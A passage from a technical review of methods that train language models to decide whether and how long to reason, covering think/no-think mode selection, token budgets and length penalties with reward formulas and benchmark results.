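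As with very early stopping, a model whose thinking block is empty may still reason in the answer section. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of the 7B model's no-think answers containing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" rose from 0.9% to 4.2% after training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Judged by the original model, correct answers with larger GRPO advantages looked more like think-mode answers, and a single training step on these advantages moved the model toward such answers. Token counts are therefore a safer measure of the saving than the share of empty blocks. In AdaptThink the effect was small, with the 7B model's no-think answers growing from 341 tokens to 426.

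### Mode collapse and the diluted mode token

Later work addresses two problems with training the choice using ordinary GRPO. One is mode collapse, in which the model ends up using one mode for every input. The other is an imbalance between the single token that selects the mode and the thousands of tokens that may follow it.

A short calculation shows how they are connected. Let $p$ be the probability of thinking on a question, and let $\bar R_T$ and $\bar R_N$ be the average rewards with and without thinking. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so the mode token gets a weight of about one over the answer's length. Call these weights $w_T$ and $w_N$. If advantages are distances from the average reward, and length does not depend on correctness within a mode, the expected push towards thinking is proportional to

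$$p(1-p)\,(\bar R_T - \bar R_N)\,\big[(1-p)\,w_T + p\,w_N\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes collapse hard to reverse. It is 0.25 when the modes are equally likely and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%. At that point, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no thinking, so they provide no comparison between the two modes.

The bracket explains why models often collapse towards short answers. It is close to $w_T$ when thinking is rare and close to $w_N$ when direct answers are rare. If an answer takes 5,000 tokens with thinking and 500 without, $w_N$ is ten times $w_T$, so the model recovers from too little thinking ten times more slowly than from too much.

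*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) reports this kind of collapse. With plain GRPO, the number of long answers per step fell below 10 out of 1,024 within 120 steps. *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that plain GRPO soon produced only answers without thinking. A model can instead collapse into always thinking when nearly all its training questions benefit from it. In *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on mathematics problems of this kind began to think on every request, including everyday ones.

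### Keeping both modes in use

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoThink, a method that gets both modes without forcing either. It adds an ellipsis ("...") after the marker that opens the thinking block. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then sometimes close the block at once and sometimes reason in full. The ellipsis does not make them reserve thinking for harder problems, though. A 1.5B model skipped thinking about equally often across eight difficulty bands on MATH-500.

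Three stages of reinforcement learning then shape the choice. The basic reward for a right answer is 2 without thinking and 1 with it, and for a wrong answer it is −1 without thinking and 0 with it. If accuracy is $a_N$ without thinking and $a_T$ with it, the average rewards are $3a_N - 1$ and $a_T$, so no-think mode wins when

$$a_N > \frac{1 + a_T}{3}$$

When the model is 93% accurate with thinking, 65% accuracy without it is enough for these rewards to favour no-think mode, while AdaptThink would require more than 88%. When accuracy with thinking is 20%, no-think mode has to exceed 40%. The rewards therefore heavily favour short answers on questions the model usually gets right, and thinking on those it usually gets wrong.

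The first stage prevents collapse by reducing the rewards of whichever mode exceeds a target share of the batch. Tu and colleagues illustrate a typical setting with a target of half. If 80% of the answers contain thinking, a right answer with thinking earns 0.4 instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −0.6 instead of 0. The second stage removes this correction and raises the token limit from 8K to 16K, so that the model can improve within each mode. The third stage favours shorter answers among the right answers to a question, and longer answers among the wrong ones.

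On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5B model started at an average accuracy of 48.6%, using 10,633 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 45.6% after the first stage, then rose to 51.4% after the second and 51.7% after the third, when it used 5,108 tokens. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, benefited less. After all three stages, it used 16% fewer tokens, but its accuracy was a point lower, at 55.7%.

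AdaCoT relies on labels from a separate language model, which judges from written principles whether each training question needs thinking. The reward has separate penalties for leaving out thinking and for overusing it. Lou and colleagues tried four combinations of these penalties on an internal ByteDance model and averaged the scores over 15 benchmarks.

| Penalty for omitted thinking | Penalty for overused thinking | Answers with thinking | Average score |
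|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4 |

A comparable model that always thinks scored 65.0, and one that never thinks scored 47.7. Picking between them at random, with thinking on 53.3% of questions, would score about 56.9. The second setting scores about six points higher because it chooses better which questions to think about or gives better answers.

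Lou and colleagues leave the mode token out of the loss during the mathematics stage to prevent collapse, which preserves the policy from the previous stage. On 1,000 everyday prompts with manually verified labels, the model's choice of mode matched the label 81.3% of the time with this measure and 50.6% without it. On a sample of real traffic, the model trained with this measure thought on 3.2% of requests from mobile devices and 12.5% from PCs, and used about 70% fewer tokens than the model that always thinks. The traffic figures do not show whether the shorter answers were as good.

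AdaThinking-E acts on the entropy of the mode token. With only two options, entropy $H$ ranges from 0 bits, when the model is certain of its choice, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Leaving out a term that keeps the first token to one of the two modes, the mode token's reward at step $k$ is

$$E = w_m\big[(1-\alpha_k)\,H + \alpha_k\,(1-H)\big]$$

The coefficient $\alpha_k$ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 during training, so the reward favours high entropy at first, which keeps both modes in use, and low entropy later, which makes the model commit to a mode. The weight $w_m$ is larger for the mode that produces more correct answers.

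Wang and colleagues tested this on images of documents, so their figures are not comparable with those for mathematics. They trained a 7B model for 2,000 steps and tested it on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and OCR-Reasoning, a harder test of reasoning about text in images. The model thought on 24.3% of ChartQA questions and 61.9% of OCR-Reasoning questions. Its accuracy was 89.1% on ChartQA and 26.5% on OCR-Reasoning. When they rewarded low entropy from the start, the model stopped thinking altogether and its accuracy on OCR-Reasoning dropped to 18.7%. When they rewarded high entropy throughout, it thought on 75.6% of ChartQA questions but only 48.4% of OCR-Reasoning questions.

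The method relies partly on human judgements about when to think, although Wang and colleagues present it as free of them. An extra term in $w_m$ favours thinking when both modes score below a chosen accuracy, and not thinking when both score in the same higher band. Without the extra terms, the model thought on 39.9% and 83.4% of questions, with slightly lower accuracy.

### Training the mode token separately

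Thinkless tackles the imbalance in the loss itself. The model first learns to produce long answers from DeepSeek-R1 and short ones from a mathematics model that answers concisely, each after its own mode token. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a right short answer earns 1, a right long answer earns slightly less, and a wrong answer earns −1. If $L_0$ is the loss term for the mode token and $L_1, \dots, L_T$ are those for the other tokens, GRPO uses the average on the left, and Thinkless uses the expression on the right:

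$$\frac{1}{T+1}\Big(L_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\Big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \alpha L_0 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$$

The mode token now has the same weight $\alpha$ in short and long answers. Fang and colleagues set it to 1/1,000. With a weight of 0.5, the model settled on a mode sooner, but it assigned questions to long reasoning before its short answers had improved. At the lower weight, the model used long reasoning more at first, because long answers were more accurate, and then less as its short answers improved in accuracy.

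After 600 steps of training, the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 thought on 13.3% of GSM8K questions. Its token use fell from 1,919 to 624, while accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.2%. On MATH-500 it thought on 51.6% of questions and used 55% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. On AIME 2024 it thought on every question, so its 61% reduction in tokens came entirely from shorter reasoning, and accuracy fell from 28.0% to 27.3%.

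Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, describe a side effect of rewarding long answers less. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, and six short ones get a reward of 1 while two long ones get 0.8. The mean reward is 0.95, and GRPO gives each long answer an advantage of −1.73. That advantage applies to every token, so training discourages the sound reasoning along with the decision to reason. Xu and colleagues instead calculate advantages from correctness alone and then add a small bonus to correct short answers, so a correct long answer can no longer get a negative advantage.

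Their second change is to weight each answer's summed token gradients in proportion to its length raised to the power $-\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, as in GRPO, a token in a 500-token answer counts 20 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. With $\beta = 0.4$, the value that worked best, it counts 3.3 times as much. They also multiply the mode token's term by 10. Without that boost, the balance between the modes hardly changed during training. With a larger boost, the model again assigned questions to the thinking mode too early.

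Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on about 600,000 examples each of think and no-think answers, then applied reinforcement learning. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, and it answered 77.6% of the questions without thinking. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.2%, with 12.5% of questions answered without thinking. Across these two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the model gained 3.6 points on average and used 43.9% fewer tokens. On GPQA, which is unlike the training questions, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.4% with 51.0% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues also ran AdaptThink and Thinkless from the same fine-tuned 7B model. AdaptThink used 39.9% fewer tokens with no change in average accuracy, and Thinkless used 41.6% fewer but lost half a point. AdaptThink's token saving thus carried over to a different starting model, but its accuracy gain did not.

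Root-token Policy Optimization isolates the decision more than any other method here, because its reinforcement learning updates only the first token. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a single line break after the opening marker to signal thinking and a double line break to signal an empty thinking block. They fine-tune a model on its own correct answers in both modes, then sample eight answers per mode for each of about 1,000 questions. Each mode's reward is its number of correct answers, compared with the same mode's average on other questions in the batch. No-think mode gets a 1/16 larger reward, but the published formula standardises rewards within each mode, which cancels this preference.

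Kim and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute for an 8B model. Most of that saving comes from using 1,000 questions instead of 40,000, since by their accounting method, updating every token on the same 1,000 questions would still take only about 3.5%. Training only one token has a clearer benefit for memory, reducing the estimated peak for a 7B model from 436 GiB to 155 GiB.

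The accuracy losses are large. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 90.5% on MATH-500, where it thought on 25.0% of questions, and from 74.4% to 52.9% on AIME 2024, where it thought on 56.4%. Choosing randomly between the original model's thinking and non-thinking modes at the same rates would give about 87.2% and 53.0%. The policy beats random choice by about three points on MATH-500 and not at all on AIME. Some of the loss comes from fine-tuning, after which the model already scored only 90.6% and 54.0%. Kim and colleagues recommend the method as a lightweight, adjustable router but do not claim that it always improves on the fine-tuned model.

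### Learning how much to think as well

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, train the choice of mode and the length of the thinking together. Before each pass through the training questions, a reference model answers every question several times, which gives its success rate $s$ and average length $\tau$. A right answer without thinking earns a fixed bonus on top of the reward for correctness. A right answer with $T$ tokens and a thinking block earns this fraction of it:

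$$e^{-0.9\, s\, T/\tau}$$

On a question that the reference model always gets right, halving the answer from its usual length raises the share of the bonus it receives from 41% to 64%. On a question that the reference model gets right 10% of the time, the same change raises the share only from 91% to 96%, so there is little incentive to shorten the answer. Shim and colleagues also adopt AdaptThink's forced split between modes.

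They trained the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured Pass@3, the share of questions with at least one right answer in three attempts. Pass@3 rose from 46.0% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 with 27.9% fewer tokens, and from 32.0% to 40.0% on AIME 2025 with 24% fewer. The model thought on every AIME question, so these changes came from what it did within the thinking block. On MATH-500, it thought on about 20% of level 1 questions and over 70% of level 5 questions. On GSM-Plus, which alters grade-school problems to make them trickier, it used 78% more tokens and its score rose from 79.4% to 85.7%.

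DeepScaleR, trained on the same problems but with no choice of mode, reached 58.0% on AIME 2024 with fewer tokens than When2Think (8,473 against 10,236). When Shim and colleagues removed the forced no-think answers but kept the rest of their method, Pass@3 was about a point higher on both AIME 2024 and GSM-Plus, but the model used 1,652 tokens on GSM-Plus instead of 1,052. The option to skip thinking mainly saved tokens on the easier questions.

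### What the policy can know and what "difficulty" means

Before thinking starts, the policy has only the question and whatever the model computes while reading it. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), which treats the choice of mode as early stopping at step zero, stresses that the policy therefore can't draw on any reasoning about the particular question. It can recognise a type of question on which thinking helped during training, but is much less likely to detect a difficulty that appears only when someone works the problem through. Thinkless seems to recognise types of question in this way on MATH-500, where it was almost certain not to think on a simple computational problem and almost certain to think on one that required more understanding and logic.

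Writing one sentence of thinking first may help a model choose whether to think further. When Lou and colleagues had their fine-tuned model assess the question's complexity in one sentence before choosing, its choices matched the labels 85.8% of the time, up from 79.5%. But the labels came from a judgement of complexity, so the sentence may have helped the model imitate the labels more than predict how much thinking would help. The researchers left the sentence out of later training because the model would have to write it for every request, including the great majority that need no thinking.

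The probability of the mode token is also not a well-calibrated estimate of success. Kim and colleagues compared the probability that Qwen3-1.7B gave to no-think mode with its accuracy and found a weak positive relationship that varied between benchmarks. Raising the threshold for skipping thinking still makes such a policy skip it less often.

Most of these methods measure difficulty by the model's own pass rate, so the same question can be hard for a 1.5B model and easy for a 7B one. This is appropriate because the benefit of thinking also depends on the model. But a low pass rate does not show that thinking helps. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time in either mode, the question is hard and thinking about it is wasted. Thinking helps only to the extent that it raises the pass rate, and AdaptThink's rule compares the pass rates in the two modes directly. When2Think uses the overall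 success rate of a reference model, so it permits long reasoning on questions that may be too hard for reasoning to help. Kim and colleagues avoid some of this waste by dropping questions that the model gets right less than 25% of the time with thinking.

Pass rates also change during training. As Thinkless improved its short answers, questions that had needed long reasoning stopped needing it, which is why committing early to a mode did harm. AdaptThink measures the original model's accuracy once, so its baseline stays fixed as the model improves, but it compares the modes using newly sampled answers.

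Finally, a pass rate requires answers that a program can check. Lou and colleagues trained on conversation and creative writing as well as mathematics, and they say they used labels partly because it is hard to measure how much worse an answer is without reasoning. Those labels describe how demanding a question looks to another model, which may differ from how much thinking would help the model being trained.

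## Setting how long to think: token budgets, length penalties and effort levels

A token budget allows lengths between zero and whatever the model would write without one. Budget methods differ in who sets the number, whether it is a limit or a target, and what enforces it. A user may ask for 2,000 tokens, the model may predict that a question needs 2,000, or developers may calculate the number from earlier attempts at the question. An answer of 300 tokens is fine if 2,000 is a limit, but 1,700 tokens too short if it is a target. Software can enforce the number while the model writes, or training can teach the model to keep to it.

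### Cutting off the thinking and forcing an answer

Software can enforce a thinking limit without any training, by counting the thinking tokens and inserting the closing marker at the limit. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also adds the heading "Final Answer" and allows 50 more tokens, which leaves the model little room to continue reasoning in the answer section. A limit on total output is cruder because it can cut the model off before it answers, as happened to Qwen3-8B in *The Coupling Tax*. Software can also enforce a minimum, by replacing the closing marker with "Wait".

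A forced cut-off guarantees a maximum length for the thinking, but tight limits reduce accuracy. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 25.7% with 6,000, 23.3% with 4,000 and 14.8% with 2,000. Very tight limits also reduce accuracy on easier questions. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested E1, a 1.5B model with separate limits for thinking and answering. It scored 72.5% on MATH-500 with a thinking limit of 4,000 tokens and 35.5% with a limit of 500.

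At moderate token limits, many forced answers are right. At an early stage of training, a 1.5B model by Wen and colleagues finished only 47.0% of its MATH-500 answers within 2,000 tokens, and the software cut off the rest. Accuracy was still 79.6%. Even if every finished answer was right, the model answered 32.6% of the questions correctly after being cut off, or about three in five of those it didn't finish. This fits Zhai and colleagues' finding that models can often answer correctly without the last part of their reasoning.

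### Training a model to keep to a stated length

A model that does not know when the cut-off will come cannot plan for it. Stating the limit in the prompt does not help much by itself, because models without special training follow such requests poorly. L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), therefore puts a requested length in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching it. If $n$ is the length of the answer and $n^*$ the requested length, the reward in the exact version, L1-Exact, is

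$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum.

BudgetThinker, the method of Wen and colleagues, also shows the model how much of its budget remains. While the model writes, software inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget. The model first learns what these markers mean from about 41,000 solved problems, each with a budget equal to the length of its solution rounded up to the next multiple of 50. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward for an answer of $n$ tokens under a budget of $B$:

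$$R = 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.15\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{format}] + 0.15\cdot\max\!\left(1-\gamma\Big(\frac{B-n}{B}\Big)^2,\,0\right)$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers over it, so the last term falls to zero when an answer exceeds the budget by a quarter.

Suppose the stated length is 2,000 tokens, every answer has the right format, and $\alpha$ in L1-Exact is 0.0003. The rewards are then:

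| Answer | L1-Exact | BudgetThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.30 |

L1-Exact penalises a response equally for being 500 tokens too short or 500 too long, whereas BudgetThinker mainly penalises overruns. With L1-Exact, a correct answer that misses the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens earns a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. This cannot happen with BudgetThinker, because a correct answer in the right format always earns at least 0.85 and a wrong answer earns at most 0.30.

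BudgetThinker's small penalty for short answers can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all the answers to an easy question are right, half with 1,500 tokens and half with 2,000. Their rewards differ by less than 0.01, but the shorter answers get an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1, the same as if half the answers were wrong. The reward therefore encourages the model to fill its budget even on questions that need far fewer tokens. Wen and colleagues count full use of the budget as a strength, which it may be on hard questions.

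An exact token target removes most of the variation in length between questions. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions of L1 to DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Before L1 training, the model averaged 3,019 tokens on MATH and 8,140 on AIME 2024. With L1-Exact, it averaged 3,734 and 4,138, so its answers became longer on the easier test and about half as long on the harder one. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.6% on MATH and from 38.8% to 22.0% on AIME. L1-Max allowed more variation, averaging 1,912 tokens on MATH and 2,979 on AIME, and scored slightly higher on both (83.5% and 25.1%). An exact length may suit an application with a fixed deadline, but it doesn't let the model adjust the length to the question.

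With the same forced cut-off for every model, the 1.5B version of BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than its starting model on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. It scored 5.7% higher than ThinkPrune, which trains with a fixed limit and gives no reward to unfinished answers. On AIME 2024 the three models were about equal, with 16.3%, 14.8% and 15.2% at a limit of 2,000 tokens and almost no difference at 10,000. Versions of BudgetThinker without the markers, or with one every 50 or 250 tokens, were less accurate.

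Wen and colleagues trained a model with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, and then with a mixture of budgets. Before the mixture, the model finished 86.8% of its MATH-500 answers within 2,000 tokens and scored 83.6% at that limit, with unfinished answers forcibly cut off. After the mixture, it finished 79.8% and scored 81.6%, but its accuracy at a limit of 10,000 tokens rose from 85.2% to 87.4%. Training a model for many budgets may make it slightly worse at a particular one.

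### Budgets that the model predicts

Users who can state a time limit usually do not know how many tokens a question needs. With SelfBudgeter, the model writes a token budget before its solution. The user can read this budget to see how long the answer will take, or fill it in beforehand to set a limit.

Li and colleagues first fine-tune the model on 3,630 solved problems with the actual length of each solution in the budget field. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward depends on the predicted budget $b$, the actual length $n$ and a tolerance $\alpha$. A right answer within the tolerance, meaning that $|n-b| \le \alpha b$, earns

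$$0.5 + 0.25\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,|n-(1-\alpha)b|}{2\alpha b}\right)$$

This ranges from 1 at the short end of the tolerance, where $n=(1-\alpha)b$, to 0.5 at the long end. A right answer outside the tolerance earns 0.5. Wrong answers earn between −0.5 and 0, with the most at the long end, to encourage the model to work longer on questions it gets wrong. A further penalty of 0.4 applies if the original model answered correctly in fewer tokens than the budget. A right answer in the required format thus earns at least 0.1, more than any wrong one.

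Rewarding the short end of the range encourages brevity, but it also rewards the model for overstating its budget. At a tolerance of 0.5, the best length is half the predicted budget. A model that needs 1,000 tokens therefore gets the most reward by predicting 2,000, and the prediction is no longer a good guide to the waiting time. Li and colleagues found that with a loose tolerance, the model began to inflate its budgets once it had learned to match them. With a tight tolerance, the budget quickly settled at whatever length the model was already using. They solved both problems by lowering the tolerance steadily from 6.0 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, the best prediction for a 1,000-token answer is about 1,111. The 1.5B model scored 21.1% on AIME 2025 when the tolerance fell steadily, compared with 10.0% when it was fixed at 0.2.

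With the full method, the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used 57% fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. On AIME 2025, it used 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.1%. The 7B model used 45% fewer tokens on AIME 2025, and its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 30.0%. On GPQA, which is not a mathematics benchmark, the 1.5B model used 72% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 33.0% to 30.7%.

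The budget accounts for only part of these savings. Li and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with rewards only for the right format and the right answer. On the easy questions of GSM8K, this model reached 84.6% with 1,258 tokens and the full method reached 84.1% with 1,232, so predicting a budget contributed little. On AIME 2025, however, the model trained without the budget rewards averaged 11,095 tokens and the full method 4,288, at similar accuracy.

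### Budgets calculated from earlier attempts

Developers can also calculate a budget for each training question from the model's own attempts. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning*, do this with the token length budget, a formula from an earlier method called DAST:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,L_r + (1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $L_r$ is the average length of the correct attempts, and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest attempt, correct or not. Suppose the correct attempts average 2,000 tokens and the longest attempt has 8,000. If 90% of the attempts are correct, the budget is $0.9 \times 2{,}000 + 0.1 \times 8{,}000 = 2{,}600$ tokens. If only 20% are correct, the budget is $0.2 \times 2{,}000 + 0.8 \times 8{,}000 = 6{,}800$ tokens.

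The number serves as a reference point during training, and nothing enforces it when the finished model answers a question. DAST calculates the budgets before training, while Cheng and colleagues recalculate them from each new group of GRPO answers. For a right answer of length $L$, the length reward is

$$\tanh\!\left(-\frac{L-L_{\text{budget}}}{L_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the length reward between −1 and 1. For wrong answers, the sign is reversed, which rewards longer attempts. In the example, a right answer of 4,000 tokens gets −0.49 when the pass rate is 90% and +0.39 when it is 20%. The total reward gives the length reward a weight of 0.3 and correctness a weight of 0.6. The total is always positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.

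Like other methods that measure difficulty by the pass rate, the formula can give many tokens to questions that the model cannot solve at any length. It also depends on the longest attempt, so if just one of 16 attempts falls into a loop and runs to the maximum length, the budget for that question rises. This effect is larger when the pass rate is lower.

There is good evidence that a budget of this sort works better than simply preferring short answers. Cheng and colleagues report results for a 7B model that originally scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 with 13,254 tokens. After training to prefer the shortest answers, it scored 33.3% with 2,737 tokens. With preferences based on the token length budget, it scored 53.3% with 6,337. Their own method, which also trains the model to label fast and slow passages of its reasoning, reached 52.8% with 4,520. However, this method shortened answers by similar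 proportions on AIME (66%) and MATH-500 (65%). The model already wrote more on harder questions, and the training seems to have scaled its answers down without changing that pattern much.

*SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training questions into tiers by how many thinking tokens the original model used. If the model answered correctly, the question gets a budget of 128 tokens if the model used up to 4,096, a budget of 4,096 if it used between 4,096 and 16,384, and no limit if it used more. Most questions therefore move down a tier. Of the questions the model got wrong, half keep their original tier and half have no limit, so that training does not push the model to shorten reasoning that is already failing.

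The reward is 1 for a right answer, with a penalty of 0.4 for exceeding the budget and another 0.4 if the thinking is shorter than 20% or longer than 120% of its original length. The second penalty prevents extreme brevity, but it conflicts with the lowest budget tier. If the original model used 2,000 tokens, the budget is 128 and the minimum length is 400, so the model always incurs at least one penalty. This happens whenever the original length was between 640 and 4,096 tokens. The model then gains nothing by shortening its thinking within the range between the minimum and maximum lengths.

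This may be one reason why SABER's modes do not keep to their budgets. SABER trains a model on 2,000 mathematics and programming examples, after which the user can choose between NoThink, FastThink, CoreThink and DeepThink. FastThink corresponds to the lowest budget tier, yet the 1.5B model averages 2,899 thinking tokens in this mode on MATH-500. Thinking still gets longer from one mode to the next, averaging 3,294 tokens in CoreThink and 5,353 in DeepThink. With an empty thinking block, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.1% to 76.3% after training, because the training data included examples with empty thinking blocks.

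The next table compares the three methods on MATH-500, using the same two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the average number of tokens. SABER's token counts include only thinking tokens.

| Method and model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SelfBudgeter, 1.5B | 74.9%, 5,327 | 78.5%, 2,327 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 1.5B | 83.9%, 5,708 | 81.0%, 1,679 |
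| SABER in FastThink mode, 1.5B | 78.9%, 8,042 | 81.4%, 2,899 |
| SelfBudgeter, 7B | 86.7%, 5,387 | 86.9%, 2,667 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 7B | 92.8%, 3,977 | 91.6%, 1,405 |
| SABER in FastThink mode, 7B | 91.5%, 8,221 | 86.5%, 1,563 |

Within each size, the figures before training differ by up to nine points of accuracy and a factor of two in length, even though the models are the same. This is presumably because prompts, sampling and limits differed. These differences are larger than most of the gains, so the table does not show which method is best. In SABER's tests, FastThink improved the 1.5B model but lowered the 7B model's accuracy by five points, leaving it only 1.4 points above its accuracy with no thinking.

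A separate model can also set the budget. In *Thinking Economically*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict whether a question needs a short, medium or long solution. The prompt then specifies a corresponding number of steps, such as three or four. They argue that a single budget for the whole solution ignores differences between its steps, and they train the reasoning model to use more tokens on difficult steps. This relaxes the assumption that a task has a single level of difficulty, but only between the steps of one answer.

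### Fixed penalties and constraints

In principle, a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every token makes a separate budget for each question unnecessary. But developers have to guess which $\lambda$ will produce the length they want, and the right value changes as the model learns. A penalty that suits the start of training may be needlessly harsh once the answers are short.

LACONIC, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets developers choose the average length instead and adjusts the penalty until the model reaches it. The reward for an answer of $n$ tokens is

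$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{n-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

After each training step, the average length $\bar n$ of the latest batch of answers determines the new multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar n}{B}-1\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ has to stay between zero and a ceiling. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and $\eta$ is 0.01. If a batch averages 3,000 tokens, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005, and if it averages 1,600, $\lambda$ falls by 0.002. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, a right answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.8, and a right answer within the budget earns 1. If the average stays below the budget, $\lambda$ falls to zero and training continues as ordinary GRPO.

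The maximum in the reward stops answers shorter than the budget from earning a bonus. Without it, at $\lambda = 0.6$, a wrong answer of 100 tokens would earn 0.57, while a right answer of 4,000 tokens would earn 0.4. Liu and colleagues trained a model with this linear reward, and its answers soon collapsed to a few meaningless tokens. The model later recovered, but it ended up with lower average accuracy than LACONIC (47.4% compared with 48.3%) and longer answers (3,281 tokens compared with 2,119).

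The maximum also has a drawback, because it penalises only the tokens after the first 2,000 in each answer. The best rule for an average budget would penalise every token equally on every question. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the resulting loss of accuracy is at most the budget divided by the maximum answer length. In their main experiment, the budget was 2,000 tokens and the maximum length about 4,000, so the proof allows a loss of up to about 50 percentage points, which is too loose to support the method without its measured results.

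Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with a budget of 2,000 and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, and average length from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. The comparison models were less accurate:

- A fixed penalty, from a method by Arora and Zanette, gave 47.2% with 3,277 tokens.
- L1-Max gave 45.4% with 2,231 tokens.
- ThinkPrune gave 49.7% with 2,819 tokens.
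- Plain GRPO gave 48.4% with 3,484 tokens, so training with a maximum length of 4,000 shortens answers without any penalty.

Accuracy falls more on hard questions and with a weaker starting model. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 38.8% to 34.8%. The 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens, lost two points on average and used 71% fewer tokens.

The budget limits only the average response length during training. In tests with a maximum of 32,000 tokens, DeepScaleR averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH and 3,976 on AIME. This flexibility is useful for a system that answers many independent questions, but a user who needs one answer within 2,000 tokens still needs a forced cut-off.

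*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the length penalty. During training, the model answers three problems in one output with a shared limit, for example 5,120 tokens. The reward depends only on the share of correct answers and the format. A long solution to the first problem may leave no room for the third, so training encourages the model to save tokens on easy problems. Wrong answers earn no reward for being short.

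After this training, the models also write less when they answer one problem at a time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 16% to 32% fewer tokens on five mathematics benchmarks and became more accurate on all of them. Its largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 70.0% to 83.3%, a difference of four problems out of 30. A 1.5B model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose on three benchmarks but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025 and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues' phrase "free lunch" fits the larger model's results better than the smaller model's.

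Answering several problems at once uses fewer tokens per problem but reduces accuracy. On AMC 2023, the trained 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 87.5% with one problem at a time to 50.0% with five, while tokens per problem fell from 2,637 to 1,013. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 22.5%. The problems share a token limit but are independent of each other, unlike the turns of an agent's task.

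Yang and colleagues conclude that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties. When they added a penalty proportional to length, accuracy collapsed to zero, even with a weight of 5 for accuracy and 1 for length. At those weights, getting one answer in three right gives an average reward of 1.67 before the length penalty, which is at most 1, so the collapsed model was getting less reward than it could have. The collapse probably came from the learning process. Whenever all the answers in a group are equally accurate, their rewards differ only by length, so training pushes towards shorter outputs. Length penalties can therefore cause collapse, but they don't always. DeepScaleR lost about four points with the fixed penalty in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, and less than one with LACONIC, which also uses a penalty.

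### Effort levels in current products

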